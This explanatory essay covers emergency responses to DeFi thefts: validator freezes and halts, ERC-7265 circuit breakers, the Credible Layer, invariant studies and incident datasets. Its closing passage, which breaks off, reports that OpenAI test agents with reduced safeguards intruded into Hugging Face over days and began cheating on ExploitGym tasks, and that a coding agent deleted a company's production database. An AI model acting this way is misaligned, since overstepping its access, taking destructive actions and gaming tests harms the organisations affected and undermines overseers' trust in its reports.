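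### Sui freezes the thief's addresses

On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited faulty arithmetic in Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui. The attacker deposited nearly worthless tokens and withdrew valuable ones, taking about $223 million before Cetus paused its contracts. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* describes how validators then changed a configuration file so their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's wallet. This required no vote or new version of the network's software. The change froze $162 million, and everyone else could keep using Sui.

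About $60 million had already gone. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* credits the validators' speed but also says the attacker was too slow to exchange most of the money. Blockworks calls the validators quick but doesn't say how long they took, so it's hard to say how much of the money was saved by their speed and how much by the attacker's slowness.

The ledger still recorded the frozen tokens as belonging to the attacker's addresses. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, published draft code that would have let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the draft within hours after users objected. Cetus then asked for a vote on a network upgrade to recover the money, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, announced it would abstain, according to cryptonews' *Sui Foundation stays neutral as $162m hack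 recovery goes to vote*.

The vote ended early on 29 May with 90.9% of the stake in favour, according to a Sui notice in iTiger's *Sui community approves on-chain vote to recover funds* (2025). The tokens went to a multisig. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* lists its keyholders as Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec. Like the withdrawn draft, the upgrade moved tokens without their holder's signature. But this time the validators had voted for it, a week after the theft, when the freeze had removed any need to hurry.

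### Cosmos Hub stops for another network's theft

Cosmos is a family of networks that each have their own validators and pass tokens to one another. One of them, Neutron, had been in maintenance mode since June 2026, and its voting token, NTRN, was very cheap. Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, describes a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" that looked like an experiment with AI and blockchain governance. Its 11 commands would replace the administrators of contracts belonging to Astroport and Drop, two applications on Neutron.

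About 11 minutes before voting closed, the attacker bought 31.6 million NTRN for $20,199 and staked them. Antipov cites an estimate that all staked NTRN was worth about $113,000, and it governed contracts holding $9.4 million. The attacker's purchase was worth less than a fifth of the total stake, so it was presumably decisive because few others had voted. The applications had their own multisig, but a network-wide vote overrode it. Compound counts only votes held before voting begins, a rule that would have made such a late purchase useless.

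About an hour before the vote ended, the attacker uploaded code with a function for withdrawing everything. Once the proposal passed, ten contracts switched to that code and the attacker emptied them. The active phase of the attack lasted about 24 minutes, according to Antipov.

Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that Neutron's operators paused the network, which trapped about $5 million. But the attacker had already moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub, so its validators stopped the Hub too. That secured another 1.2 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, worth about $2.2 million. A transfer of more than $300,000 was stuck at THORChain, a network for swapping tokens between blockchains, and was due to return to the Hub. The remaining $1.8 million was on Ethereum.

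The Hub was down for 24 hours and 48 minutes, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026). It restarted at 12:00 UTC on 23 September, so it must have stopped at about 11:12 the day before. The validators moved the ATOM to a multisig that several of them control. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov's figure of 1,227,121 fits the other accounts.

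Nothing on the Hub itself was faulty, but its users lost access to their money for a day to protect about $2.5 million stolen elsewhere. Preparing the transfer and getting enough validators onto the same software probably took some of that day. If the Hub's software had supported a file of blocked addresses like Sui's, it could have frozen the same ATOM without stopping anyone else.

### The way out through Ethereum

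| | BNB Chain, 2022 | Sui, 2025 | Neutron and Cosmos Hub, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by validators | Full halt, then blacklist | Refused the thief's transactions | Full halt of both networks |
| Time to stop | At most six hours | "Quickly", no time given | No time given |
| Amount contained | About $429 million | $162 million | About $7.5 million |
| Amount that escaped | About $127 million | About $60 million | $1.8 million |
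| Effect on other users | No transactions for several hours | None reported from the freeze | No transactions on the Hub for almost 25 hours |

Between 19% and 27% of the money escaped in each case, and the thieves sent all or part of it to Ethereum. Validators on one network have no authority over another, so a halt can't freeze money that has already crossed a bridge. It can still keep the rest from leaving, even long after the theft itself.

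After a large theft on the network Cronos in August 2026, its validators went further than a halt and rewound the ledger. The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit* reports that they discarded almost 11,000 blocks. This removed the thief's balances on Cronos, along with nearly two hours of everyone else's transactions, but couldn't recover $6.29 million already on Ethereum. An honest user who had moved tokens to Ethereum during those two hours would now have them on both networks, unless somebody corrected the bridge's records.

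Defenders can also try to stop funds from leaving the network. When someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, about $320 million, from the Liquid Network in September 2026, the network halted and its operators disabled the computers that connect it to Bitcoin. Its developers also asked exchanges to stop accepting or paying out Liquid's version of bitcoin. White reports that 3,400 bitcoin came back. But the people who took it had described themselves from the start as well-meaning security researchers, so they might have returned it anyway.

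### Who may stop a network

The main argument for these interventions is the money they saved. CoinDesk took BNB Chain's relatively small loss as evidence that the risk of halting had been worth taking. Cetus's depositors would have struggled to see why validators should process a transaction that everyone knew came from a thief.

BNB Chain wrote that decentralized chains "are not designed to be stopped" while explaining how it had stopped its own. Critics worry about how this power will be used next. After the Sui freeze, David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called censorship in response to one application's failure a slippery slope. Others warned that regulators could force validators to censor again. The software that lets validators block a thief also lets them block a dissident or a company under sanctions.

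The Sui Foundation replied that neither it nor Mysten Labs could block addresses or control validators. That may be literally true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because if validators all follow the same informal request, the effect is much the same as if they had been ordered to. Blockworks reports that each validator needs a bond of 30 million SUI, then about $114 million, and suggests that this makes the foundation's wishes hard to refuse, presumably because validators depend on it for part of the bond. The foundation said in a statement, quoted in Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025), that "a large number of validators" were ignoring the addresses.

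Marc Zeller, who led governance work at Aave, wrote that Aave would never deploy on Sui. Less than a year later, Arbitrum's Security Council used a more concentrated version of this power to take back ether that the Kelp thief had borrowed from Aave. A court then restricted what Arbitrum could do with the ether, which gave the critics some support too. Once people know that somebody can move funds without a key, they have a reason to ask a court to direct how that power is used.

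Elem and Talmon call this the immutability–intervention paradox. Users demand intervention during a crisis, but in calmer times they regard the power to intervene as a back door. Elem and Talmon compare this power to emergency powers in constitutional democracies, which usually must be proportionate and used only to end the emergency. Such powers also tend to last. Israel, their example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency declared in 1948.

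By those standards, Sui's response is the easiest of the three to defend. The freeze affected only the suspected addresses, and validators could have lifted it by changing the file again. The step that was hard to reverse came a week later, after a vote. But the vote was weighted by stake, so the largest holders and the validators they backed had the most say, and many of the exchange's users may have had little. The vote also came too late to authorize the freeze, which validators had imposed without a published rule on what evidence they needed or how someone wrongly blocked could appeal. Several developers and researchers later asked for one.

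## ERC-7265 and the Credible Layer: limits enforced before a transaction completes

Sui's validators could refuse the thief's transactions only after someone had recognised the theft. Developers can instead write a rule into software that checks every transaction. One failed check undoes an entire atomic transaction, so such a rule can stop a theft that no outsider could interrupt.

Harvest Finance, for example, lost about $33.8 million in an attack in October 2020. Harvest issued shares in return for deposits of USDC, a dollar token, and valued its holdings using prices from the exchange Curve. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces one of the attacker's transactions. The attacker took out a flash loan, distorted the price of USDC on Curve and deposited 49.98 million USDC, for which Harvest issued too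 many shares. The attacker then reversed the distortion, redeemed the shares for 50.30 million USDC, and repeated this twice before the transaction ended, gaining about $320,000 each round.

The first deposit raised the number of shares from 127.58 million to 179.04 million. A cap of 160 million shares, which no honest user had ever reached, would have made that transaction fail. The attacker could have tried again with a smaller deposit, but Chen and colleagues judge that the smaller profit would not have covered the cost of moving Curve's price.

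### A general limit on outflows

Few developers know in advance which number a thief will push out of range. ERC-7265 therefore limits how much money can leave a protocol in a short time, because most thefts take out a lot quickly. An ERC, or Ethereum request for comment, is a proposed design that any developer can adopt. Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet published this one in July 2023. According to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023), they had found that protocols rarely lose more than 25% of their funds suddenly unless someone is robbing them.

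A protocol that adopts ERC-7265 sends outgoing tokens through a separate circuit breaker contract, which keeps a running total for each token. The contract passes the tokens on to the user unless the total exceeds the threshold. In that case, it either makes the whole transaction fail or holds the tokens for a waiting period, whichever the developers chose.

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and lets 25% leave per period, and the breaker makes excess withdrawals fail. A thief who tries to take everything at once gets nothing, but one who has read the contract takes exactly $25 million, the largest possible loss in one transaction, and repeats the theft in the next period. The total loss then depends on whether the 25% is calculated from the original sum or from what remains.

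| Periods used | Total stolen, 25% of the original sum | Total stolen, 25% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $50 million | $43.8 million |
| 3 | $75 million | $57.8 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $68.4 million |

The thief can take the first allowance immediately, so with hourly periods they can take four in three hours. If periods start at fixed times, the thief can take one allowance just before a new period begins and another just after. An allowance that refills gradually prevents this.

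The limit therefore gives operators time to pause the protocol. Perpl's *Withdrawal Rate Limiter* describes a similar hourly limit and says operators have at least one full cycle to respond. Kelp's keyholders took 46 minutes, so they would have responded within the hourly cycle. The limit doesn't help if the thief can change it, as happened at Drift.

The running total can also miss a theft if it adds deposits and subtracts withdrawals, because money that enters and leaves in the same transaction cancels out. The Harvest attacker withdrew about 50 million USDC three times, but the vault's balance fell by only about 1.3%, so a 25% limit on net outflow would not have stopped the theft.

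### When honest users want to leave

Now suppose that a rumour, rather than a theft, leads depositors to try to withdraw $60 million. The first $25 million leaves and everyone else has to wait. If the limit in each period is 25% of what remains, the last of these depositors gets out in the fourth period. Nobody has lost any money yet, but depositors who know about the limit have a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, before others use up the allowance. People with fast software will usually be first. If a real theft caused the rush, the thief also competes with honest users for each new allowance.

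Anyone with enough money can block withdrawals on purpose. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, an essay from the investment firm Ethereal Ventures, objects above all to this power of a single user to stop a whole protocol. An outsider can deposit money, wait until the breaker no longer treats it as new, and withdraw it all. To use up the whole allowance in the example, the outsider's deposit *D* must equal a quarter of the new total:

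*D* = 0.25 × (100 + *D*), so *D* ≈ $33.3 million.

The outsider gets the deposit back, so the attack costs only fees and whatever the money could have earned elsewhere.

Holding the excess tokens instead of rejecting the withdrawal doesn't solve this by itself. The security company Zellic audited the Yeet protocol, which had built in the breaker. In *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, Zellic warned that once an administrator lifts the limit, everyone can claim the held tokens at once, including whoever triggered the breaker. Administrators also had no way to take stolen tokens back from the queue. Zellic advised Yeet to consider whether it needed the breaker.

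### Few signs of adoption

ERC-7265 apparently never got past the proposal stage. The Ethereal Ventures essay, written some time after the proposal, reports no known live use. Gitcoin's *EIP-7265 Alliance* (2024) shows that supporters were still applying for money to promote the design in April 2024. The code repository of DeFi Circuit Breaker, the group behind the reference version, lists no releases. *[SNIP] Circuit Breakers*, a plan to bring the design to the Starknet network, describes its own code as unfinished. *DeFi Circuit Breakers in 2026* (ohmygod, 2026), an anonymous blog post, also calls ERC-7265 a standard that nobody implemented, though this is weak evidence.

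The idea behind ERC-7265 has lasted longer than the standard itself. Perpl's limit is one example. Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* describes another, a breaker with the same two parts as ERC-7265: an allowance that refills and extra room for recent deposits. Simpler caps have also worked in a real attack. In October 2025 a thief stole $1.8 million from Abracadabra.money by exploiting six outdated lending contracts. Dotcom's *Defensive Protocol Design* credits the contracts' lending limits with keeping the loss small enough for the protocol to cover from its treasury.

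### Rules that the network enforces

A protocol can use ERC-7265 only if its contracts call the breaker, so older contracts that nobody can change cannot use it. The Credible Layer, made by Phylax Systems, puts the check in the network instead. In January 2026 it became part of Linea, a network built on Ethereum. Software called a sequencer decides which transactions enter Linea's blocks and in what order.

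Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* explains how a protocol's developers write and deploy an assertion, a short program that describes something that must never happen to their contracts. The sequencer passes each incoming transaction to a separate program, which simulates it and runs every assertion that applies. An assertion can compare the ledger before and after the transaction, or before and after one call inside it. If all the assertions pass, the transaction goes into the block. If any fails, the sequencer drops the transaction before it executes.

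This could have helped Balancer's older pools, which nobody could pause, if they had been on such a network and someone had thought of the right rule. The lender Euler uses a rule that no single transaction may make a healthy account eligible for liquidation. Elem and Talmon report that the first adopters each wrote between one and six assertions. *Lagoon*, a case study of one adopter, describes five assertions that guard against false accounting in that adopter's vaults.

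The checks seem fast enough. In an early test that Phylax reported in *Credible Blocks*, 900 assertions added about 50 milliseconds to the time it took to build a block with 1,900 transactions, 599 of which broke a rule.

The design works best where one operator controls what enters the blocks. On Ethereum, a thief whose transaction is rejected by one builder could send it to another. *Credible Blocks* proposed paying builders to enforce assertions and taking their security deposits if they let a violation through, but that protects a contract only in blocks built by participants. Another team's April draft, *feat(l2): integrate Phylax Credible Layer into L2 sequencer* (avilagaston9, 2026), would add the layer to a second sequencer program.

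Users of the Credible Layer must trust a protocol not to write a rule that traps them, although Linea's guide says the layer requires no new trust because users already rely on the network to include their transactions. A careless or dishonest team could register an assertion that blocks every withdrawal. To reduce this danger, Linea makes all active assertions public, and a new one takes effect only after a timelock, which gives users a chance to leave. The timelock also prevents a team from adding a rule to stop an attack already under way.

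### The claim of no false positives

Elem and Talmon write that the Credible Layer has zero false positives by construction. The claim is fair in the sense that an assertion only checks whether a transaction breaks a rule, while a monitoring program estimates how likely the transaction is to be an attack and is sometimes wrong. But users care whether the layer blocks honest transactions, and that depends on the rule.

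Linea's starter guide describes its example rule as preventing unauthorised changes of a contract's owner, but the code rejects every change of owner. In the guide's last step, the developer tries to transfer ownership with the rightful owner's key and confirms that the transfer fails. A sample in *credible-std*, Phylax Systems' code library, rejects any transaction that lowers a contract's balance, and its test uses an ordinary withdrawal to show that the rule works. As written, both rules block honest users, though they are teaching examples and a real protocol would write narrower ones.

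Even a well-chosen rule can block a transaction that doesn't break it. *Designing Assertions*, a guide for developers using the layer, warns of "false drops" when an assertion runs too often and exceeds its computing limit. It also lists unusual states, such as a vault with no shares, as common sources of false positives. Developers can look for such mistakes by replaying old transactions against a new rule, which *Backtesting Assertions* (Odysseas.eth, 2026) recommends doing for both ordinary activity and known attacks. Replays can't show whether the rule would wrongly block something no user has done yet.

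Outsiders will find it hard to check how often the layer makes mistakes or stops attacks. A transaction that fails inside a contract stays in the block, where anyone can count it, but one that the sequencer drops leaves no trace on the ledger. Linea's announcement names four protocols that use the layer but no theft that it has prevented.

### Trace2Inv's test on 27 past attacks

Chen and colleagues measured how well such rules would have worked. They collected 27 attacks on Ethereum protocols between February 2020 and August 2022, which caused more than $2 billion in losses. They also built Trace2Inv, a tool that derives rules from a contract's past transactions. For example, it sets a cap on tokens leaving in one call at the largest amount seen so far. Trace2Inv learned each rule from the first 70% of a contract's history and tested it on the remaining 30% and the attack.

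| Rule | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Honest transactions blocked | Attacks still unprofitable once the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing allowance a call may bring | 18 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Cap on tokens leaving in one call | 17 | 0.4% | 12 |
| Only ordinary accounts may call, not contracts | 15 | 0.2% | 15 |
| No deposit and withdrawal from one account in the same block | 11 | 0% | 10 |
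| Combination that blocked the most attacks | 23 | 3.99% | 20 |
| Best combination with under 1% false positives | 20 | 0.28% | 18 |

The paper's abstract gives the 23 attacks and the 0.28% in one sentence, but they come from different combinations. The combination that blocks 23 attacks also rejects about 40 of every thousand honest transactions. The one with the 0.28% rate rejects about three per thousand, but it blocks three fewer attacks.

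The last column matters most, because attackers can read the rules. The cap on computing allowance stopped 18 attacks that had not been designed to avoid it, but an attacker who knew about it could get past it by changing one number. The cap on outgoing tokens was harder to evade, because many of these thefts needed to move a large sum through the contract at once and would have failed if the sum were split up. In all ten of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined, honest users who hit that cap could make several smaller withdrawals instead.

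Both combinations would block fewer attacks on today's Ethereum than the table suggests, because both include the rule against calls from contracts. Chen and colleagues warned that an upcoming Ethereum upgrade would let attackers bypass this rule completely. Dotcom confirms that the usual check for such calls has been unreliable since the Pectra upgrade, which lets ordinary accounts run code.

The false-positive rates are also rough estimates. One contract had only five transactions before its attack, which leaves one or two for the test. However, two of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real thefts that nobody had reported.

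The limit on total shares that would have saved Harvest did poorly elsewhere. It blocked seven attacks, but it also blocked 7.9% of honest transactions because a successful protocol eventually outgrows its old limit. Developers have to keep such limits up to date or choose rules that fit their own protocol more closely. Half of the 2,181 rules that Chen and colleagues found in audited projects made sense only for the protocol that used them.

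### Klas's objection: a blocked liquidation

An average false-positive rate is a poor guide to how a limit performs on the days when a blocked transaction does the most harm. Klas (2026), in *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect*, argues that an outflow limit tight enough to stop a thief will also stop a liquidator during a crash. Klas nonetheless supports limits and has built a system of this kind.

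Suppose the protocol in the earlier example is a lender and its $100 million is all in one collateral token. The price falls, and loans of $32 million, backed by $40 million of collateral, become risky. Liquidators start to repay the loans and take the collateral, but the limit stops them after they have taken $25 million of it. Their repayments don't offset these withdrawals, because they are in another token and the breaker counts each token separately. That leaves $12 million of loans backed by $15 million of collateral. If the price drops another 30% before the next period, that collateral is worth $10.5 million and the lender is $1.5 million short, even though nothing was stolen.

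The lender Maker had a similar problem in March 2020, for a different reason. Dotcom recounts that the program most liquidators relied on could not handle a sudden rise in transaction fees. The few remaining bidders took the collateral for less than the usual price.

A protocol could exempt liquidations from the limit. Klas considers this reasonable where the contract itself calculates how much collateral a liquidator may take. But that calculation depends on a price, and a thief who can falsify the price can make healthy loans look risky and take their collateral without hitting the limit. Alternatively, the protocol could keep a limit on liquidations but set it high enough to allow the liquidations a crash would trigger.

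Another reply is to delay the payment but not the withdrawal. In Klas's design, users can always close a position in full, which ends their exposure to price changes. Any amount over the limit goes into escrow and is released gradually, and the team can take it back if it turns out to be stolen. This answers both of Zellic's complaints. It should also defeat many thefts that rely on flash loans, since a thief whose proceeds are in escrow can't repay the loan.

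Escrow works less well for liquidators, because many of them sell the collateral in the same transaction to repay what they borrowed. If they have to wait for the collateral, they need their own money and bear the risk of a further price fall, so fewer will take part just when the lender needs them. More generally, according to the Ethereal Ventures essay, a breaker in one protocol can break any atomic transaction that passes through that protocol. Klas accepts that other contracts would have to adapt.

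Klas's main answer is to use several layers. The contract checks each transaction, the limit slows any theft that gets through, and a program outside the blockchain compares the protocol's records with its assets and sends a pause command if they don't match. On the Sui network, the program can make this comparison about four times a second, so the limit only has to slow the theft until the pause arrives. Klas also recommends setting the limit as a fixed sum rather than a percentage, since a thief might inflate the total first. Klas would add a second limit on gross outflow, which deposits can't offset and which would have caught Harvest's attacker.

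Klas also advises against counting users' withdrawals of their own money, because doing so would trigger the limit on every busy day. This advice is hard to reconcile with the essay's main example, in which a thief creates vault shares backed by nothing and redeems them. The contract processes these redemptions as ordinary withdrawals, so the limit helps only if it counts ordinary withdrawals. Using the limit this way means that some honest users will have to wait.

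A fast pause can shorten the wait for depositors because it allows a looser limit. Suppose the protocol with $100 million allows $2 million in withdrawals every five minutes. A depositor who wants $10 million gets the last of it after 20 minutes. If the program stops a thief within the first five minutes, the thief takes $2 million instead of $25 million. But if the pause fails and nobody notices, the thief can take the whole $100 million in just over four hours.

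## What two incident datasets show about speed and success

Parallel's pause came within seconds and Drift's almost two and a half hours late, but well-known cases like these can't show how fast operators usually respond. Two datasets cover many more incidents. Zhou and colleagues collected 181 incidents on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022, which together cost at least $3.24 billion. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

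### Pauses from 2018 to 2022

Of the 183 victims that Zhou and colleagues identified, 87 had an emergency pause. Only 51 of those used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

| Time from the start of the incident to the pause | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 |
| No pause within 48 hours | 36 |

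The median delay was between 6 and 12 hours for the 51 protocols that paused within two days, but between 24 and 48 hours for all 87 that could have paused. A dataset that includes only completed pauses therefore makes defenders look much faster than they were.

Many of these victims had some warning, because 56% of the attacks left a rescue window. The longest window, before the attack on Formation.Fi, lasted about 25 days. Attacks on flaws in a protocol's financial design, such as a price that a trader could distort, left an average of one hour. One window of 26.5 hours pulled that average up, so most must have been much shorter. At the time, Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could analyse a new contract quickly enough to use the window. BackRunner and LookAhead have since tried to do this.

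Using a statistical model, Zhou and colleagues linked faster pauses and public disclosure to less harm from an attack, but they found no strong evidence that having a pause function or a past audit helped (p = 0.21). A pause function helps only if someone uses it. The sample is also poorly suited to measuring the benefits of prevention, because it includes only victims and leaves out every protocol that prevention saved. In a separate comparison, attackers had hit 4% of 563 audited protocols and 15% of 213 unaudited ones. Audited protocols may also have had more careful developers, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

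### A grid of scope and authority

Elem and Talmon classify 601 of their 705 incidents, with losses of $9.6 billion, as technical exploits in which an emergency power could have helped. Somebody used such a power in 130 cases. For 52 of these, they could verify the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

They arrange emergency powers in a grid of 15 cells, with scope (breadth) in the rows and authority (who may act) in the columns. These are some of their examples:

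| | Fixed keyholders | Delegated council | Vote or community decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain's halt | Poly Network's validators, 2021 | Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft |
| One asset | Tether's and Circle's freezes | A board's stop on transfers out of Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Yearn's destruction of stolen tokens |
| One protocol | Balancer's pause | Aave's guardian | Maker's emergency shutdown, since abandoned |
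| One feature | Rari's stop on borrowing, 2022 | dYdX's limits on one market, 2023 | Maker's limits on exchanging USDC, 2023 |
| One account | Sonic's freeze of a thief's account, 2025 | StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens | Sui's vote on the Cetus funds |

The grid separates who can intervene from how broadly they can do so, two choices that people often confuse. A protocol can let a few people act quickly without letting them stop everything, and a vote can authorise something as narrow as moving the tokens in one account.

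The columns are less clear than they look. Elem and Talmon count BNB Chain's validators as keyholders but treat the Sui validators' freeze as the action of a delegated body. There is also no column for programs, so Balancer's pause, which they describe as automatic, is grouped with pauses that people had to wake up to sign. This grouping makes the columns less useful for studying speed.

Elem and Talmon used the 52 cases to test whether narrow actions work as well as broad ones. Actions against one account or feature had an average success of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for actions against a whole protocol or network. These differences are small, and Elem and Talmon acknowledge that they did not directly measure disruption to other users. A narrow action can be easier to evade. Sonic froze suspected accounts within two hours of the Balancer theft,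 but 78.5% of the money was still lost because the attacker used signed approvals to move it through another address.

### Why the slowest group had the highest success rate

| Who decided | Cases | Median time | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

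Elem and Talmon conclude that delegated councils are the best compromise, since they act faster than votes and attract less distrust than a few keyholders. The five votes show why a protocol shouldn't respond more slowly, even though the table, taken literally, might suggest that it should.

Success here appears to mean the share of the money at stake that was saved or recovered. Sui's vote scores 73%, which matches the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen before the vote. Gnosis Chain's vote scores 100% for recovering funds that an earlier freeze had kept in place. Maker's vote also scores 100%, but it responded to a fall in the price of USDC, not a theft. People rarely organise a vote to recover money that is already gone, so most failures that would lower this average never reach a vote.

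Keyholders, by contrast, often act when the theft is nearly over, and those attempts count as failures. Cork Protocol's team paused its remaining markets within about an hour of an attack in May 2025, but the attacker had already drained the first market, and consulting more people would not have saved it.

The groups are also so small that one case can change the result. The paper still contains figures from an earlier classification, which averaged 73.2% for six votes and 48.6% for eight councils, compared with 87.8% for five votes and 54.4% for nine councils in the current one. Both vote averages imply a total of about 439 percentage points, so the case removed from that group must have scored roughly zero. The case added to the council group must have scored about 100% to raise its average to 54.4%. A change like this would leave most of the apparent advantage of votes over councils,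 but it might remove much of the councils' lead over keyholders.

According to the project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework, most of these interventions prevented either more than 80% of the loss or less than 20%. The keyholders' average of 38% is therefore closer to a 38% chance of saving nearly everything than to a typical saving of 38%.

Councils also protected the most money, $0.88 billion. If that total includes the $611 million returned after the Poly Network theft, more than two thirds of it comes from one case whose outcome depended heavily on the thief.

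### Did responses become faster?

The newer dataset shows much faster responses, but it starts the clock later. Only one protocol in Zhou and colleagues' older sample paused within an hour of the incident's start, while half of the keyholders in Elem and Talmon's newer sample acted within about 30 minutes of the first credible alert. Elem and Talmon's median therefore corresponds roughly to time to contain and leaves out time to detect. The 78 minutes before Lido learned of the Kelp theft would count in the older dataset but not in the newer one.

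The newer sample also includes only well-documented interventions. Automated attack detection services have probably made some responses faster, but the two medians can't show by how much.

The forum post *Legitimate Overrides*, which announces the newer dataset, makes the stronger claim that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025. On the project's website, the same two figures are the average share of losses prevented by interventions within 60 minutes (82.5%) and after 24 hours (10.9%). Elsewhere on the same page, they are used to compare early and recent interventions, without the years. It is very unlikely that all these comparisons would produce the same two figures.

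The first-hour figure of 82.5% saved is also hard to believe. Half of the keyholders' interventions took about 30 minutes or less. If those saved 82.5% on average, the average for all keyholder interventions would be at least 41%, even if the slower half saved nothing, but the paper reports 38.0%.

Other figures from the project also conflict. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* counts 157 successful interventions, although the paper reports only 130 interventions of any kind. That is 157 out of 601 eligible incidents, or 26%, which is also the share of the money that the project considers saved, so somebody may have applied the dollar percentage to the number of incidents. Until the project explains these figures, the rise from 10.9% to 82.5% is not good evidence of progress.

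### Incidents that neither dataset records well

According to the Legitimate Intervention Framework site, people are more likely to publish successes than failures, which would make the record look too good. Keyholders have a success rate of 67.6% in the full set of 130 interventions, but about 38% in the verified 52. If the 67.6% is right and measures the same thing, keyholders did better than councils, whose rate was 54.4%, and the paper's ranking reverses. The project also inferred many response times from the timestamps of blocks and proposals, so some are less precise than they look.

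Both datasets start mainly from lists of incidents that caused losses. An attack that took nothing, like the one on Parallel, may never enter such a list, even though it would be the best evidence for a fast pause. False alarms are missing for the same reason, so neither dataset can show whether faster responses are worth the extra interruptions.

### What an hour is worth

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for choosing between emergency mechanisms. For a mechanism *m* and possible attacks *h*,

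ExpectedCost(*m*) = CentralizationCost(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (Time(*m*) × DamageRate(*h*) + BlastRate(*m*)).

CentralizationCost is the cost to the protocol of users distrusting the power, even if nobody ever uses that power. Pr[*h*] is the probability of an attack, Time is how long the mechanism takes to stop the attack, and DamageRate is the loss per minute until then. BlastRate is the one-time cost of disrupting other users.

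Suppose a protocol faces a 5% chance of an attack that costs $2 million a minute. If a council takes 90 minutes to stop it, the expected loss is 0.05 × 90 × $2 million = $9 million. If keyholders take 30 minutes, it is $3 million. If both would cause the same disruption, the keyholders are worth having as long as distrust of them adds less than $6 million in costs.

That last comparison is difficult to make. Elem and Talmon calculate the cost of distrust as the market value of the protocol's token, times a discount for the mechanism, times one minus the community's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. With neutral sentiment and a token worth $500 million, an extra discount of 1.2% would cancel the $6 million benefit, and nobody knows the discount that closely. Elem and Talmon used a program to measure sentiment in 271 posts, but they didn't compare the results with token prices, so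 their data can't show that sentiment changes the cost. They do say these costs are better treated as aids to thinking than as quantities a designer can measure.

The formula also understates the cost of long pauses. Elem and Talmon argue that the disruption is a one-time shock because a three-hour pause doesn't affect three times as many people as a one-hour pause. But it does affect them for longer, and depositors in Lido's vault couldn't withdraw for 27 days. One version of BlastRate divides daily trading volume by the 1,440 minutes in a day. For a protocol with $100 million in daily volume that pauses completely, this gives about $69,000 before an adjustment for the community's culture, whether the pause lasts an hour or a month.

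The probability of an attack is uncertain too. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the eligible losses, so the estimate depends mostly on rare disasters. Elem and Talmon describe the losses with a power law, a curve that allows for such extremes, and cite a test with p < 0.001 as confirmation. In the usual version of that test, a p-value this low means the data do not fit the curve well, but the losses are clearly concentrated even without the test.

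### When everything goes at once

A larger problem is that the formula multiplies time by a constant rate of loss. The example assumes the protocol has at least $180 million to lose. If it has only $50 million, the money is gone after 25 minutes, and neither keyholders who act after 30 minutes nor a council that acts after 90 can save any of it.

Now suppose the protocol does have $180 million and a thief takes all of it in one transaction. The loss is $180 million after both 30 and 90 minutes, so the faster response saves nothing. But a designer who averaged the loss over 90 minutes would calculate the same $2 million a minute and $6 million benefit.

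*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025), which covers 298 attacks, reports that 71.2% of exploits execute within a single transaction. This is compatible with the rescue windows that Zhou and colleagues found, because those windows come before the theft. If 71.2% of possible attacks on this protocol took everything at once and the rest drained it steadily, the hour would be worth about $1.7 million instead of $6 million. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because a late pause can still prevent a second theft, as it did at Kelp.

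Under the formula, every minute saved is worth $100,000. But when a theft takes only one transaction, a faster response helps only if it comes before that transaction. If the thief publishes a contract one minute before the theft, cutting the response time from 90 minutes to two saves nothing, but responding within a minute of publication saves the full $9 million.

Elem and Talmon recommend keyholders or councils for protocols exposed to flash-loan attacks because these groups respond fastest. But a flash-loan theft takes only one transaction, so a group that needs 30 minutes to respond to an alert will be too late to stop the first theft. Such a protocol needs a check inside the transaction, or a program that can pause the protocol as soon as the attacker's contract appears.

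## Two AI agent incidents: an intrusion over days and a deletion within seconds

AI agents, like thieves on a blockchain, can do harm over a long period or all at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent days on an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Less than three months earlier, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call.

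### One action every 22 seconds

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

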